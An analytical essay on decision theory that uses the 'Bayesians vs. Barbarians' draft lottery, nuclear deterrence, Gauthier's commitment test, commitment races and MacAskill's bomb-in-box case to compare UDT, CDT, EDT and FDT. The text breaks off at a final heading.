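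A UDT agent has a selfish reason to fight only if her policy is linked to the policies of the people who would protect her if the lottery passed her over. These people play the role of Omega in Nesov's game. Suppose instead that the others will fight whatever she does, for reasons unconnected with hers. Before the draw, a policy of fighting is still worth 0.91 to her, but a policy of fleeing is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9995 = 0.99995, so she should flee even though she is updateless.

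### Who would rewrite themselves?

Yudkowsky's AIs all change their code before the draw. Whether each would want to depends on the decision theory it starts with.

Suppose that *s* is 0.5 and that nobody can see anyone else's code. A CDT agent treats the others' edits as independent of her own. If the others have all edited themselves to fight, editing is worth 0.91 to her and leaving her code alone is worth 0.99995. If none of them has, editing is worth about 0.455, because she might have to fight alone, and leaving her code alone is worth 0.5. She leaves her code alone in both cases. Editing therefore poses the same kind of dilemma as fighting, and because every member reasons this way, nobody edits and the community surrenders.

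This creates a difficulty for the remark in brackets. In this version of the lottery, CDT agents don't want to rewrite themselves, but they don't fight either. So an agent that doesn't want to rewrite itself won't necessarily fight. CDT still isn't reflectively consistent in general, since CDT agents want a different theory for Newcomb's Problem.

The result changes if the members can inspect each other's code. Each can then install a rule under which she fights if selected, provided that everyone else has installed the same rule. If a CDT agent refuses, the rule no longer commits anyone to fight, and she gets 0.5 instead of the 0.91 she would get by accepting. She therefore accepts, for the same reason that a CDT gunner would submit a program that cooperates only with its twin.

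Some readers of *Bayesians vs. Barbarians* doubted that shared code would provide this assurance. One found it much easier to imagine how someone could cheat than how the others could trust what they saw. Another pointed out that the members would need to know that the displayed code was the code running, and that no one would alter it between the inspection and the battle. These objections matter most for CDT agents, who will bind themselves only if the others can see them do it.

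EDT and TDT agents would edit themselves even in private, because each expects the others to do whatever she does. Before the draw, they expect 0.91 if they edit themselves and 0.5 if they don't. If they haven't edited themselves by the time the lottery selects them, they flee. This makes them the clearest examples of the agents in Yudkowsky's story, who have to rewrite themselves in order to fight. A UDT agent gets the same 0.91 without editing anything.

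### Has the selected soldier changed her mind?

LessWrong introduces UDT as a remedy for dynamic inconsistency. The draft seems to produce this inconsistency, since a member who welcomed it before the lottery wants to escape it once selected.

Yudkowsky uses a pair of choices from the economist Maurice Allais to show how costly a real conflict can be. Many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500. The same people would rather have a 33% chance of $2,500 than a 34% chance of $2,400. Yet the second choice is a 34% chance of facing the first. Suppose a switch determines which option they will get if they get to play. Before finding out whether they do, they will pay a penny to set it to the $2,500 gamble. If they do get to play, they will pay another penny to switch it back to the certain $2,400, leaving them two cents poorer with the switch where it started.

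Something similar can happen in the draft. Suppose a machine forces every selected member to fight while it is switched on, and all of them would flee without it. If *s* is 0.5, then before the draw each member would give up anything less than 0.41 to have the machine on. After the draw, each of the 100 selected members would give up anything less than 0.4 to have it off.

But the selected soldier has not reversed her preference. Even before the draw, she would have preferred a machine that switched itself off if the lottery selected her. If the whole army then fled, her prospects would have been 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, which is better than 0.91. She accepted a machine that stayed on because the others would not have agreed to exempt her. Her conflict is with the other members, not with her earlier self. She can therefore desert without being dynamically inconsistent, and anyone who calls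 her irrational has to rely on a broader standard, such as reflective consistency.

By that standard, her critics can point out that a community of 1,000 UDT agents has a total value of 910 after the war, while a community whose selected members flee has 500. The deserter can reply that 90 of the first community's members are dead, and that each of them would have done better if all 100 had fled. This is the same disagreement as in Nesov's game, except that the 900 people who gain from the fighting actually exist.

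### When death is certain

The model can be made more general. Let *q* be a soldier's chance of surviving and *f* the fraction of the community that the lottery selects. The two thresholds are then:

Fighting beats surrender for a selected member when *s* is below *q*

The draft beats surrender before the draw when *s* is below 1 − *f*(1 − *q*)

The gap between them is (1 − *f*)(1 − *q*), or 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with the numbers above. In this range, only an updateless choice or a commitment will make a selfish member fight; being linked to the other soldiers is not enough. The gap widens as the fighting becomes deadlier and as the draft takes fewer people. If everyone has to fight, *f* is 1 and the gap closes, because there are no civilians and nobody learns anything from the draw.

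Yudkowsky's soldiers are willing to march to their deaths. If death is certain, *q* is 0, and the first threshold falls to 0 while the second falls only to 0.9. A selfish member will then never fight merely because the other selected members decide as she does. They would all die if they fought and would all live under the barbarians if they fled, which is better unless such a life is worse than death.

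Yudkowsky's post leads up to the lottery with Newcomb's Problem, voting and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each, the agent can still expect to gain from her choice when she makes it. For selfish agents, these examples support fighting when there is some chance of survival and the alternative is worse. They don't support accepting certain death, which requires the stronger and more controversial step of following a policy even after learning that one has lost by it.

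### Caring about the others

Real people usually care at least a little about those they protect. Yudkowsky says in the same post that a rational agent can fight to the death if she cares enough about what she is protecting. How much she has to care depends heavily on whether she thinks the other selected members will decide as she does.

Let *w* be the weight she gives to each other member, where 0 means that she is selfish and 1 means that she values everyone as much as herself. Suppose *s* is 0.5 and the 100 selected members will decide alike. If they fight, the other 999 people get

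900 × 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 909.9

between them. If they flee, the others get 999 × 0.5 = 499.5. Fighting therefore gives the others 410.4 more and costs her 0.4. She should fight if *w* is above 0.4 / 410.4, or roughly one thousandth.

| Value of surrender (*s*) | Smallest weight at which she should fight |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 1/7,100 |
| 0.5 | about 1/1,030 |
| 0.8 | about 1/160 |
| 0.9 | about 1/14 |
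| 0.91 | 1 |

For most values of *s*, an agent who cares even slightly about other people does not need the updateless step. EDT and TDT recommend that she fight even if she knows she has been selected, fully updates on it, and is certain to die. If *s* is 0.5 and death is certain, she loses 0.5 by fighting and the others gain 900 − 499.5 = 400.5, so she needs to give their gain a weight of only about 1/800.

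In the last row of the table, where she gives everyone equal weight, the threshold is the same before and after the draw. An impartial agent wants the largest total, and the total doesn't depend on whose name came up, so there is no conflict for updatelessness to resolve. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post made the related point that a society where everybody had the same aims wouldn't need a lottery, because the people best suited to fighting would go.

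Concern for others gives a CDT agent much less reason to fight, because she considers only the effect of her own desertion. Suppose *s* is 0.5 and she expects the other 99 to fight. Deserting raises her prospects from 0.1 to 0.9995, a gain of about 0.9. It also lowers the chance of victory by 0.001, and victory is worth 0.5 more than defeat to each survivor. Since 909.9 others are expected to survive, their total expected loss is 0.001 × 0.5 × 909.9, or about 0.45. She should stay only if she values each of them at least about twice as much as herself.

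So even an impartial CDT agent would desert, but the community has no reason to complain. By its own valuation, the hundredth soldier adds less to its safety than her life is worth, and under the rule for desertions given above it would have done best to send 98. Once two soldiers have left, a third desertion does more harm than good, so an impartial CDT agent would stay, and an army of such agents would remain nearly complete. CDT agents who valued each other's lives at one thousandth of their own would all desert, while EDT or TDT agents with almost the same slight concern for each other would stay.

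This makes the draft a poor test of whether people reason updatelessly. Someone who goes willingly after the lottery selects her may be following the policy she would have chosen beforehand. But she may instead go only because she cares a little about what happens at home and thinks the others will do as she does.

### When only some reason this way

Suppose again that the members are selfish, but that only 400 of the 1,000 reason alike, including 40 of the 100 whom the lottery selects. Whether these 40 should fight depends on what the other 60 do.

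If the 60 will flee regardless, the 40 can give their side a 53.5% chance of winning by fighting. If the 60 will fight regardless, perhaps because they enjoy it or fear punishment, their side has a 74.7% chance of winning even if the 40 flee.

| | Correlation is enough to make them fight | An updateless choice is also needed |
|---|---|---|
| **All 100 reason alike** | *s* below 0.1 | *s* from 0.1 to 0.91 |
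| **40 reason alike, 60 flee** | *s* below 0.056 | *s* from 0.056 to 0.84 |
| **40 reason alike, 60 fight** | Never | *s* below 0.64 |

Deserters benefit from the linked group's fighting but don't necessarily remove its reasons to fight. With *s* at 0.5 and the 60 fleeing, the prospects before the draw are worth 0.77 to a member who would never fight and 0.70 to a UDT agent in the linked group. The UDT agent does worse than the people who leave the fighting to her, but if her group also fled, everyone would get 0.5.

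In the last row, the linked group takes advantage of the others. When 60 soldiers will fight regardless, the 40 have less reason to join them, because they can expect to survive in freedom most of the time without fighting. If *s* is between 0.64 and 0.91, the 40 should let the others fight according to UDT, although the whole community would have been right to hold the draft if everyone had reasoned alike. A UDT agent fights to secure the benefits that depend on her policy, not out of loyalty to the army, and those benefits are smaller when others can be relied on to fight.

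These figures assume that a small army still has a fair chance of winning. If 40 soldiers had no chance, fighting would only get most of them killed, and a selfish agent should flee under any of the five theories. A commenter on *Bayesians vs. Barbarians* feared a similar problem in the real world. He accepted that a perfectly rational community could resist the barbarians, but suspected that a community's fighting strength might first fall as it became more rational and recover only much later. He thought the most rational societies of the day had not yet recovered. In the model, this could happen if members lost their old reasons for fighting before enough of them had acquired linked policies.

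### Unequal risks

Yudkowsky specified that no agent could predict the lottery. This condition is essential, because if a member knows the lottery will select her, she values the draft at 0.1, not 0.91. If *s* is 0.5, she would rather surrender, and she has no selfish reason to edit her code or to agree to anything.

Partial knowledge is less likely to make members refuse. A member whose chance of selection is *p* values the draft at 1 − 0.9*p*, so she prefers it to surrender as long as *p* is below (1 − *s*) / 0.9. That limit is about 56% when *s* is 0.5 and 22% when *s* is 0.8. So if surrender is bad enough, members can face quite unequal risks without anyone refusing.

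A few leaks may not matter either. Suppose ten of the 100 find out in advance and slip away, while the other 990 members don't know whether they have been selected. Losing ten soldiers creates a 3% chance of defeat. With *s* at 0.5, the draft is still worth about 0.90 to everyone else. But if all 100 can find out in advance, the draft collapses.

One critic of Yudkowsky's post objected that an army of randomly selected people would be slaughtered by an army of young, strong and healthy people. The critic added that a lottery weighted towards the fittest would be no different from the drafts Yudkowsky condemned. Yudkowsky replied that coordination is more complicated when some people can bear risks more efficiently than others. He suggested that people could still take an equal risk if everyone were liable to recruitment as a teenager. But he asked whether being liable because one was born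 with genes that make one good at fighting is the same sort of equal risk.

UDT's answer to his question depends on the agent's prior. Suppose the community will draft its 100 strongest members, and Clara has always been one of them. If her prior describes the community but leaves open which member she will be, she had a 10% chance of being among the strongest, so "fight if you are strong" was worth 0.91 and she should fight. If her prior already includes her strength, the same policy was worth 0.1, and with *s* at 0.5 she should flee. She doesn't wish for another decision theory in either case, so reflective consistency doesn't determine which prior she should start from.

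### People who never agreed

Everyone in the model prefers the draft because they all give surrender the same value. Suppose instead that most members put *s* at 0.5, but Dora puts it at 0.95, perhaps because she expects to live almost as well under the barbarians. The draft is worth 0.91 to her even before the draw, so she would rather surrender. If the majority holds the draft anyway and she is selected, none of the five theories gives her a selfish reason to fight, because she never preferred the draft to surrender.

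A UDT agent fights if "fight when selected" was the best policy by her prior, whether or not she agreed to the lottery. She would fight even if she first heard of it when her draft letter arrived, just as she would pay Omega without having agreed to the game. A CDT agent who enthusiastically signed an agreement to fight has no reason to honor it unless breaking it would have consequences she dislikes or she cares about keeping her word.

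Many people instead judge desertion first by whether the soldier agreed to serve. One reader said the post read like a dystopia, and that no government should have the right to force citizens to become soldiers. She also wondered whether the rationalists would exile people who grew up among them and then opted out. She thought desertion was wrong for a soldier who had freely accepted the terms, but quite justified for one who had been forced to join. Another commenter replied that this country would respect everyone's freedom, since all its members would come to the same decision and accept the lottery in advance.

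That reply works only if there is nobody like Dora. It also requires a way to tell her apart from Edith, who puts *s* at 0.5 but hopes to enjoy the victory without taking part in the draw. Both refuse to sign. Edith would accept the draft if refusing meant that everyone surrendered, while Dora would welcome the surrender. An official who saw only the two refusals could not tell which of them was free-riding.

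Yudkowsky's argument covers only people who would have preferred the lottery to its alternative before they knew the result. He did not extend it to drafts as governments practise them, which he described as tools of kings who need toy soldiers, not as a people's collective attempt to reach a better outcome. He thought the Americans who fled to Canada to avoid serving in Vietnam were right.

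## Retaliation after deterrence has failed

A draft lottery sends some people to their deaths so that their community can win a war. A community can also try to prevent the war by being ready to retaliate against an attacker, even if retaliating would ruin the community itself. If the attack comes anyway, deterrence has failed, and retaliating will no longer protect anyone.

Suppose that peace is worth 1 to a community, defeat is worth 0.3, and retaliation is worth 0 because it would bring general destruction. A rival will attack with probability 0.5 if it expects no retaliation and with probability 0.05 if it expects retaliation. If the rival can tell which kind of community it faces, the two dispositions are worth:

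Ready to retaliate: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95

Not ready: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65

After an attack, however, retaliating brings 0 and accepting defeat brings 0.3.

A bluff would be better still if it worked. A community that seemed ready to retaliate but would really accept defeat would get 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.965. If the rival discovered the bluff, this would fall to 0.65, so bluffing is better than a sincere threat only if the risk of discovery is below about 5%.

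### Kavka's paradoxes

Five years before he published the toxin puzzle, Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, examined the morality of threats in cases where bluffing would probably fail. His main example is a nation that relies on nuclear weapons to deter its rival and fears that leaks or spies would expose a bluff. He says that a defender is in a Special Deterrent Situation if he correctly and reasonably believes four things:

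- To prevent a terrible and unjust offence, he probably has to intend to harm innocent people if it occurs.
- This intention would very probably prevent the offence.
- Both the offence and the retaliation would do enormous harm, and the retaliation would do roughly as much as the offence or less.
- If the offence occurred anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka assumes that when a great deal of harm and injustice is at stake, the right act is the one with the best expected results, provided it carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. The defender is therefore right to form the intention to retaliate but would be wrong to act on it.

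This contradicts what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. The principle seems to cover conditional intentions too. A man who intends to kill his neighbour at the next insult is hardly better if the insult never comes. Kavka replies that most intentions matter only because they lead to acts, whereas a deterrent intention influences the rival directly, and the defender forms it hoping never to act on it.

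Kavka's next paradox is that a rational and morally good defender cannot form this intention at all. A defender who doesn't accept the conclusive moral reasons against retaliating as conclusive for him is not moral, and one who accepts them but is still disposed to retaliate is not rational. He can vow to retaliate, but Kavka counts this only as trying to form the intention. A rational intention has to come from the agent's view of the reasons for the act itself, and the defender has reasons only for having the intention.

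The toxin puzzle raises the same difficulty without the moral question, since the toxin harms only the person who drinks it. Anyone who wins the million dollars is also certain to face the decision whether to drink, while a community that is ready to retaliate has a 95% chance of never having to decide whether to do so.

### Does a rational commitment make the act rational?

In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), Gauthier argued that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliation, it is also rational to retaliate. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he describes the way of deliberating he had defended. When the time comes to act, the agent carries out her threat if her decision to make it was reasonable given what she knew, and if she had allowed for the circumstances she now faces. The community in the example allowed for a 5% chance of attack, so on this view it should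 retaliate.

Gauthier defends keeping to such plans with a variation on the toxin puzzle. Suppose the billionaire would accept a mechanical arrangement as proof of intention. The person lies strapped to a couch all night with a tube in her mouth, and in the morning a time lock releases the toxin. This would surely be worth doing for a million dollars. But making up her mind to drink would bring the same money without the miserable night, so Gauthier concludes that making up her mind must be rational too. An opponent can agree that it would be, if she could do it, and still deny that drinking would be rational. Gauthier answers that a rational person would then have to get around her own rationality to get the money.

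McClennen's theory of resolute choice, set out in a 1990 book, also supports carrying out the plan. As Yudkowsky explains it, a sophisticated chooser expects her later self to have other priorities and takes precautions, as Ulysses did, while a resolute chooser keeps to her plan without them. A sophisticated community would expect to lose its nerve after an attack, so it might build a machine that retaliates automatically. If building the machine lowered the payoff by 0.1, the community would get 0.85 instead of the 0.95 a resolute community would get. Yudkowsky thinks it is better still to decide in a way that gives the same answer when planning and when acting, so that resoluteness isn't needed. His claim about the draft concerns agents who decide this way and so don't have to hold themselves to a decision they would now reject.

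Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, agrees that it can be right to form the intention to retaliate but denies that it is then right to carry it out. Gauthier had called this combination inconsistent. Lewis answers that he is judging two different acts: "To form an intention today is one thing. To retaliate tomorrow is something else." He finds it sad that the right act may cause the wrong one.

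Lewis also considers an argument for Gauthier's side. An agent cannot form an intention just by muttering "I shall retaliate." She has to give herself a desire that will move her to retaliate, and retaliating will then satisfy one of her real desires. Lewis replies that retaliating would be rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire would clash with everything else she wants.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit used the term "rational irrationality" for cases in which it is rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally. In his example, a man takes a drug that makes him irrational when a robber threatens his children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that superstition may have a similar effect on ordinary people. Someone who fears bad luck if she takes the billionaire's money and then refuses the toxin may find it easy to intend to drink it.

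Gauthier objected that the drugged man's ravings were rational because they were useful in convincing the robber. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, answers by supposing that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the ravings have no use. Before the robber leaves, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them and beats his children because he loves them. On Gauthier's view these acts are rational, since they result from a disposition that the man benefits from having. Parfit finds this hard to believe.

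His example is a strong objection to judging acts by the dispositions they come from, but UDT does not imply that burning the manuscripts is rational. The robber responds to the drug and would leave just as soon if the man sat quietly, so a policy gains nothing by including burning manuscripts. In the deterrence example, by contrast, the rival holds back because of what the community would do after an attack.

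Parfit reports another objection, from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, which does affect the case for UDT. Gauthier began with the ordinary theory of self-interest, on which an act is rational if it is expected to be best for the agent. He argued that, by this theory's own standard, people should replace it with his, and concluded that his was true. Kagan replied that if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two conflict, and if the ordinary theory is false, its implications about what people should believe don't matter.

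A causal theorist can say the same about reflective consistency. If CDT is true, an agent who replaces it adopts a false but useful theory, and if CDT is false, the fact that it recommends a replacement is no evidence for that replacement. Using reflective consistency as a test against CDT therefore requires a separate argument that a true theory of rational choice must recommend its own use.

### Gauthier's revised test

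By 1994, Gauthier no longer thought that an agent should carry out every commitment it had been reasonable to make. He begins with a farmer whose crops ripen before her neighbour's. She wants his help with her harvest and can get it only by sincerely assuring him that she will help with his. She is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, so she will gain nothing by helping him after her own harvest. But if she could not give a sincere assurance, each would harvest alone, which is worse for her than helping and being helped.

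Gauthier thinks she should keep her word, but he doesn't think people should keep every assurance. Someone who promises to meet a friend, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview, should break the promise if the friend would hardly mind. He also thinks people should sometimes keep an assurance even if they could have given a better one. A buyer might offer $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50. If buyers refused to pay whenever they realised they had offered too much, sellers would be foolish to deal with them.

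Gauthier therefore holds that it is rational to keep an otherwise disadvantageous assurance only if one expects keeping it to make one's life go "better than had one given no assurance at all". The agent makes this comparison when it is time to act, using what she knows then.

He extends the test to other commitments. The agent compares how well she expects her life to go if she chooses the best act compatible with her commitment with how well she expects it would have gone if she had never committed herself. If the first is at least as good as the second, she should keep the commitment. Otherwise she should do whatever is now best for her.

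The person in the toxin puzzle passes the test. She would now be better off refusing to drink, but even if she drinks, she has a million dollars that she would not have had without intending to drink.

### Failed threats and unlucky promises

Carrying out a failed threat does not pass Gauthier's test, because it leaves the person who made the threat worse off than if she had never made it. In his example, two neighbours maintain a lane together, and one threatens to let it deteriorate if the other stops helping. The other stops anyway. If the first neighbour carries out her threat, she has no usable lane. If she had never made it, she would have maintained the lane alone, which she prefers.

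The community is in the same position after an attack. Retaliating is worth 0, whereas if it had never been ready to retaliate, it would have had an even chance of peace and got 0.3 at worst. It should therefore accept defeat. Unlike the farmer, who has to keep her word only after receiving her neighbour's help, the community has to retaliate only if its threat has brought no benefit.

If the community knows that it will reason this way, it cannot sincerely threaten to retaliate, so it gets 0.65 instead of 0.95. Gauthier accepted that if the new account was right, his earlier defence of deterrence was mistaken, and he found this somewhat embarrassing.

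Some promises also fail the test. Gauthier supposes that if the farmer helps her neighbour in return for his help, she has an 80% chance of ending up with 8 and a 20% chance of ending up with 0. Harvesting alone gives her 5. Before she knows how things will turn out, exchanging help has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so she would like to promise to help whatever happens. But if she is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves her with 0, when she would have had 5 without it.

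So the only promise she can sincerely make is to help if she is lucky. Her neighbour gets 10 if she returns his help, nothing if she doesn't, and 9 if they work separately. Her promise is worth only 8 to him, so he declines, and she gets 5.

Gauthier does not discuss a draft, but a soldier selected by lottery is in much the same position as the unlucky farmer. In the earlier figures, fighting is worth 0.1 to her. Suppose the community would have surrendered if its members had not committed themselves to fight. If surrender is worth 0.5, the commitment has made her worse off, and by Gauthier's test she should flee. If surrender is worth 0.05, the commitment has benefited her even though she was selected, so she should fight. If the others would have fought whatever she did, her own commitment gained her nothing, and she should flee whichever value surrender has.

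The next table compares the revised test with UDT. It assumes that each agent made a sincere commitment beforehand and that the commitment had the intended influence, although Nesov's agent had no chance to make one.

| | Result of keeping the commitment | Result of never making it | Revised test | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Toxin, after payment** | $1,000,000 and a day of illness | No money, no illness | Drink | Drink |
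| **Hitchhiker in the city** | Alive and $1,000 poorer | Probably dead | Pay | Pay |
| **Nesov's coin after tails** | $100 poorer | No loss | Refuse | Pay |
| **Selected soldier, surrender worth 0.05** | 0.1 | 0.05 | Fight | Fight |
| **Selected soldier, surrender worth 0.5** | 0.1 | 0.5 | Flee | Fight |
| **Community after an attack** | 0 | At least 0.3 | Accept defeat | Retaliate |

The revised test agrees with UDT when the person who keeps the commitment has still gained from it, but not when she has lost and only other people, or luckier versions of her, have gained. In the hitchhiker, coin and soldier cases, the test gives the same answers as the most likely reading of TDT.

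### The price of the revised test

A community that follows the revised test would rather be one that retaliates, because it would then get 0.95 instead of 0.65. The test is therefore reflectively inconsistent in Yudkowsky's sense. Gauthier did not use that term, but he recognised that his rational agent cannot make some commitments that would benefit her.

Gauthier considered returning to his earlier view and decided against it. An agent who makes a threat believes that threatening is her best course, and when the threat fails she learns that it wasn't. This is new information even if she always thought that failure was likely. If she carries out the threat, she knowingly continues on a course that is making her life worse. Gauthier concluded that no way of reasoning can guarantee that an agent's acts will look best from every point in her life. He gave priority to the moment of action,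 unlike UDT, which gives priority to the agent's prior.

He did justify some threats by treating them as parts of a longer policy. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. One act of retaliation may cost the firm more than it gains, but the firm can still be better off than if it had never had the policy.

Suppose the community faces the same danger every year and retaliation ruins only the year it happens in. After two years of peace and one of retaliation, its total is 2. Without the policy it could have expected 3 × 0.65 = 1.95, so retaliating just passes the test. But suppose retaliation would destroy the community, which could otherwise have expected another twenty years. Its total is still 2, compared with 23 × 0.65 = 14.95 if it had never had the policy. Gauthier calls a threat to bring disaster on oneself apocalyptic, and thinks a rational agent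 cannot sincerely make one.

Parfit's coconut story shows why counting past benefits is questionable. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One regularly threatens to explode a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to kill them both unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that the other man should refuse and die.

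Parfit adds that the man would have died long ago without his disposition to ignore threats, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. If past benefits count, the man should refuse the coconut even now. Parfit sees no reason for him to die for a disposition merely because it once saved his life. Gauthier's defence of policies has a similar consequence for soldiers. A woman who was not selected in several earlier lotteries may have gained enough from the practice to make it rational for her to fight. A younger woman selected in her first lottery may flee, although both face the same danger for the same cause.

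### What UDT and FDT imply about retaliation

Under UDT, the community retaliates because, evaluated from before the attack, the policy of retaliating has a value of 0.95 and the policy of accepting defeat has a value of 0.65. The formula for FDT gives the same result, because the community imagines its decision function outputting "retaliate" in response to an attack, which lowers the probability of attack to 0.05. The variant of FDT that updates on observations would instead have the community accept defeat, because the attack has already happened.

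An updateless community does not have to retaliate against every attack. Suppose that half of the 5% chance of attack comes from accidental launches that would happen whatever the community's policy, and that the community can recognise them. Retaliating against these deters nobody. If it retaliates only against deliberate attacks, its expected value rises from 0.95 to 0.95 + 0.025 × 0.3 = 0.9575. But the rival might then disguise a deliberate attack as an accident. If the exception raises the chance of an attack by more than about one percentage point, the community should go back to retaliating against every attack.

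In the draft, even slight concern for others could give selected members a reason to fight. Here, such concern gives the community a reason not to retaliate, since retaliation would kill many people and protect nobody. Suppose the community cares about the people it would kill abroad and counts their deaths as a loss of 5. Being ready to retaliate is then worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.70, which is still better than 0.65, so under UDT it should retaliate. After an attack, however, retaliating is worth −5 and accepting defeat is worth 0.3.

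In the draft case, impartiality removed the conflict between judgements made before and after the draw. With deterrence, the conflict is sharper for an impartial community than for a selfish one, because it would have to kill large numbers of people it cares about for the sake of a peace it has already lost.

### Racing to commit first

The rival can commit itself too. Suppose there is a probability *k* that it has bound itself to attack whatever the community would do, and that otherwise it responds to deterrence as before. The community's dispositions are then worth:

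Ready to retaliate: 0.95(1 − *k*)

Not ready: 0.65(1 − *k*) + 0.3*k*

Readiness to retaliate is better only if *k* is below one half. If the rival can convince an updateless community that it has probably bound itself, and the community takes this into account, the community will give up its readiness. The rival therefore has a reason to bind itself first, and the community has a reason to settle its policy before the rival does.

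Daniel Kokotajlo described this danger in 2019 as the problem of commitment races. Suppose that two states, North and South, both claim a province. If they share it, each gets 0.65. If one commits to fighting for the whole province and the other gives way, the first gets 1 and the other gets 0.3. If both commit, they go to war and each gets 0. If both hurry to commit, they have equal chances of committing first, but with probability *t* they commit at the same moment and go to war. Each state's expected payoff is then 0.65(1 − *t*).

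If South waits, North gets 1 by hurrying and 0.65 by waiting. If South hurries, North gets 0.65(1 − *t*) by hurrying and 0.3 by waiting. Hurrying is better for North in both cases if *t* is below about 54%, and the same is true for South. So both hurry, although each would do better if both waited. Hurrying also leaves them little time to find out what the other wants or consider whether their commitments are wise.

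Updatelessness can make the race worse, even though updateless agents don't need to bind themselves in advance. If North refuses to let South's commitment influence its policy, it acts as though it had committed first, and South can do the same. Dai and Yudkowsky ran into this difficulty in their discussion of TDT, when the result depended on which agent's resolution came first in the order of reasoning.

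One reply is that similar agents should see that they will both hurry or both wait, but this works only if they are confident enough that they are similar. If *t* is 20%, North should wait if it is more than about 73% confident that South's decision comes from the same computation as its own. The threshold falls to 63% if North is sure that South will hurry whenever the two reason independently.

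Another reply is to refuse to give in. If South will never yield to such a commitment, North gets 0 by making one and 0.65 by sharing, so it has no reason to make one. Gauthier suggests that the rational response to people who make threats may be a policy of resisting them, and that threats might therefore be irrational in a world of fully rational people. But a policy of resistance is also a commitment, and it can be fatal if someone makes a threat anyway, as in the case of the man with the coconut.

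The states could also make conditional commitments, like the programs that read each other's code. North would share the province if South's policy was to share it, and would otherwise fight. Neither state would then gain by committing first. This works only if each can verify the other's policy and both agree on what counts as sharing. If each believes it is entitled to three fifths of the province, both can keep their commitments and still go to war.

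## The bomb in the box: accepting death because of a prediction

A community gains nothing by retaliating after an attack, but its threat to retaliate might have kept the peace. In contrast, MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes someone who has made no threats or promises but who, under FDT, would die to save $100.

An agent with a happy life is the last person in the universe. She must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left box is free but holds a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of the agent and put the bomb there because the simulation took the right box. If the simulation had taken the left box, the predictor would not have put a bomb in it. The predictor made only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and left a note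 saying that she expected the agent to take the right box.

CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking the left box, because if the agent's decision function had output "left", the simulation would have taken the left box too and there would be no bomb. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) accepts that FDT recommends the left box and argues that this recommendation is correct.

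### Before and after the note

Suppose the agent counts burning to death as a loss of $10 million. Before the prediction, her expected loss depends on what she would do if she saw a bomb:

Take the left box: 10⁻²⁴ × $10,000,000 = $10⁻¹⁷

Take the right box: (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $100 ≈ $100

Someone who would take the left box almost always finds it empty and pays nothing, while someone who would take the right box almost always finds a bomb in the left one and pays to avoid it. A person is therefore better off being disposed to take the left box, unless she values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion. If everyone who has ever lived, roughly a hundred billion people, faced the boxes once and had this disposition, the chance that any of them would burn is about one in ten trillion.

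Once she has seen the bomb, the left box costs her $10 million and the right box costs her $100.

With these values, it is better beforehand to be someone who would take the left box even if the predictor is much less accurate, as long as it errs less than about once in 100,000 cases. One commenter on MacAskill's post complained that tiny chances of a horrible death confuse people, and suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and raising the error rate. At an error rate of 1%, the expected losses beforehand are $10 for the left box and $99 for the right. An agent who sees the fine in the left box must still explain why she should lose $1,000 when she could lose $100.

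### A sacrifice that helps nobody

In the draft, a selected soldier who cared even slightly about the people at home usually had a reason to fight, provided the other soldiers would decide as she did. The agent with the boxes has nobody to care about and no reputation to protect, and nobody will ever predict her choices again. By Gauthier's revised test, she should break even a sincere resolution to take the left box, because keeping it would leave her worse off than if she had never made it.

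The agent's only remaining reason to take the left box is that doing so is part of the policy that was best before she saw the bomb. The loser of Nesov's coin toss has the same kind of reason to pay Omega, but she gives up $100 for a chance at $10,000. Here the agent gives up her life to save $100, and the policy was still best because it made this outcome so unlikely.

### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill thinks FDT violates a basic constraint on any decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each action would bring her should choose the action with the highest utility. She doesn't need a theory of expected utility, since each action has only one possible outcome.

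Some people hold that nobody should be completely certain of anything about the world. MacAskill answers that an agent is certain of everything in her evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

Guaranteed Payoffs also applies to Parfit's hitchhiker, who knows that he is safe in the city, and to the loser of Nesov's toss, who knows that the coin came up tails. According to the principle, both should keep their money. Several commenters made this point about the hitchhiker, and one added that someone who followed the principle could not make credible promises. So a person who thinks the hitchhiker should pay cannot consistently use Guaranteed Payoffs against FDT. She may still think the bomb is different, but she needs another principle to explain why.

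The principle permits Ames to stay at his mortar, because he does not know what Bell will do. But it forbids a selfish soldier from fighting when she knows that fighting will kill her and that her side will win without her.

MacAskill accepts that it can be good to be the sort of person who pays or cooperates. He proposes a global version of CDT, which evaluates acts, people and anything else separately by their effects. In the hitchhiker's case, it is best to be the sort of person who pays, but the best act is to keep the money. Parfit called this rational irrationality, but MacAskill doesn't, because on his view the disposition to pay is rational and the act of paying is not.

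Demski replied that one can also evaluate the output of the agent's algorithm. If changing that output would also change the simulation, then by MacAskill's own global standard the best output is "left", even though the best act is to take the right box. MacAskill can answer that the agent has to perform an act and so needs the verdict on acts, but ordinary CDT already gave her that verdict.

### It almost never happens

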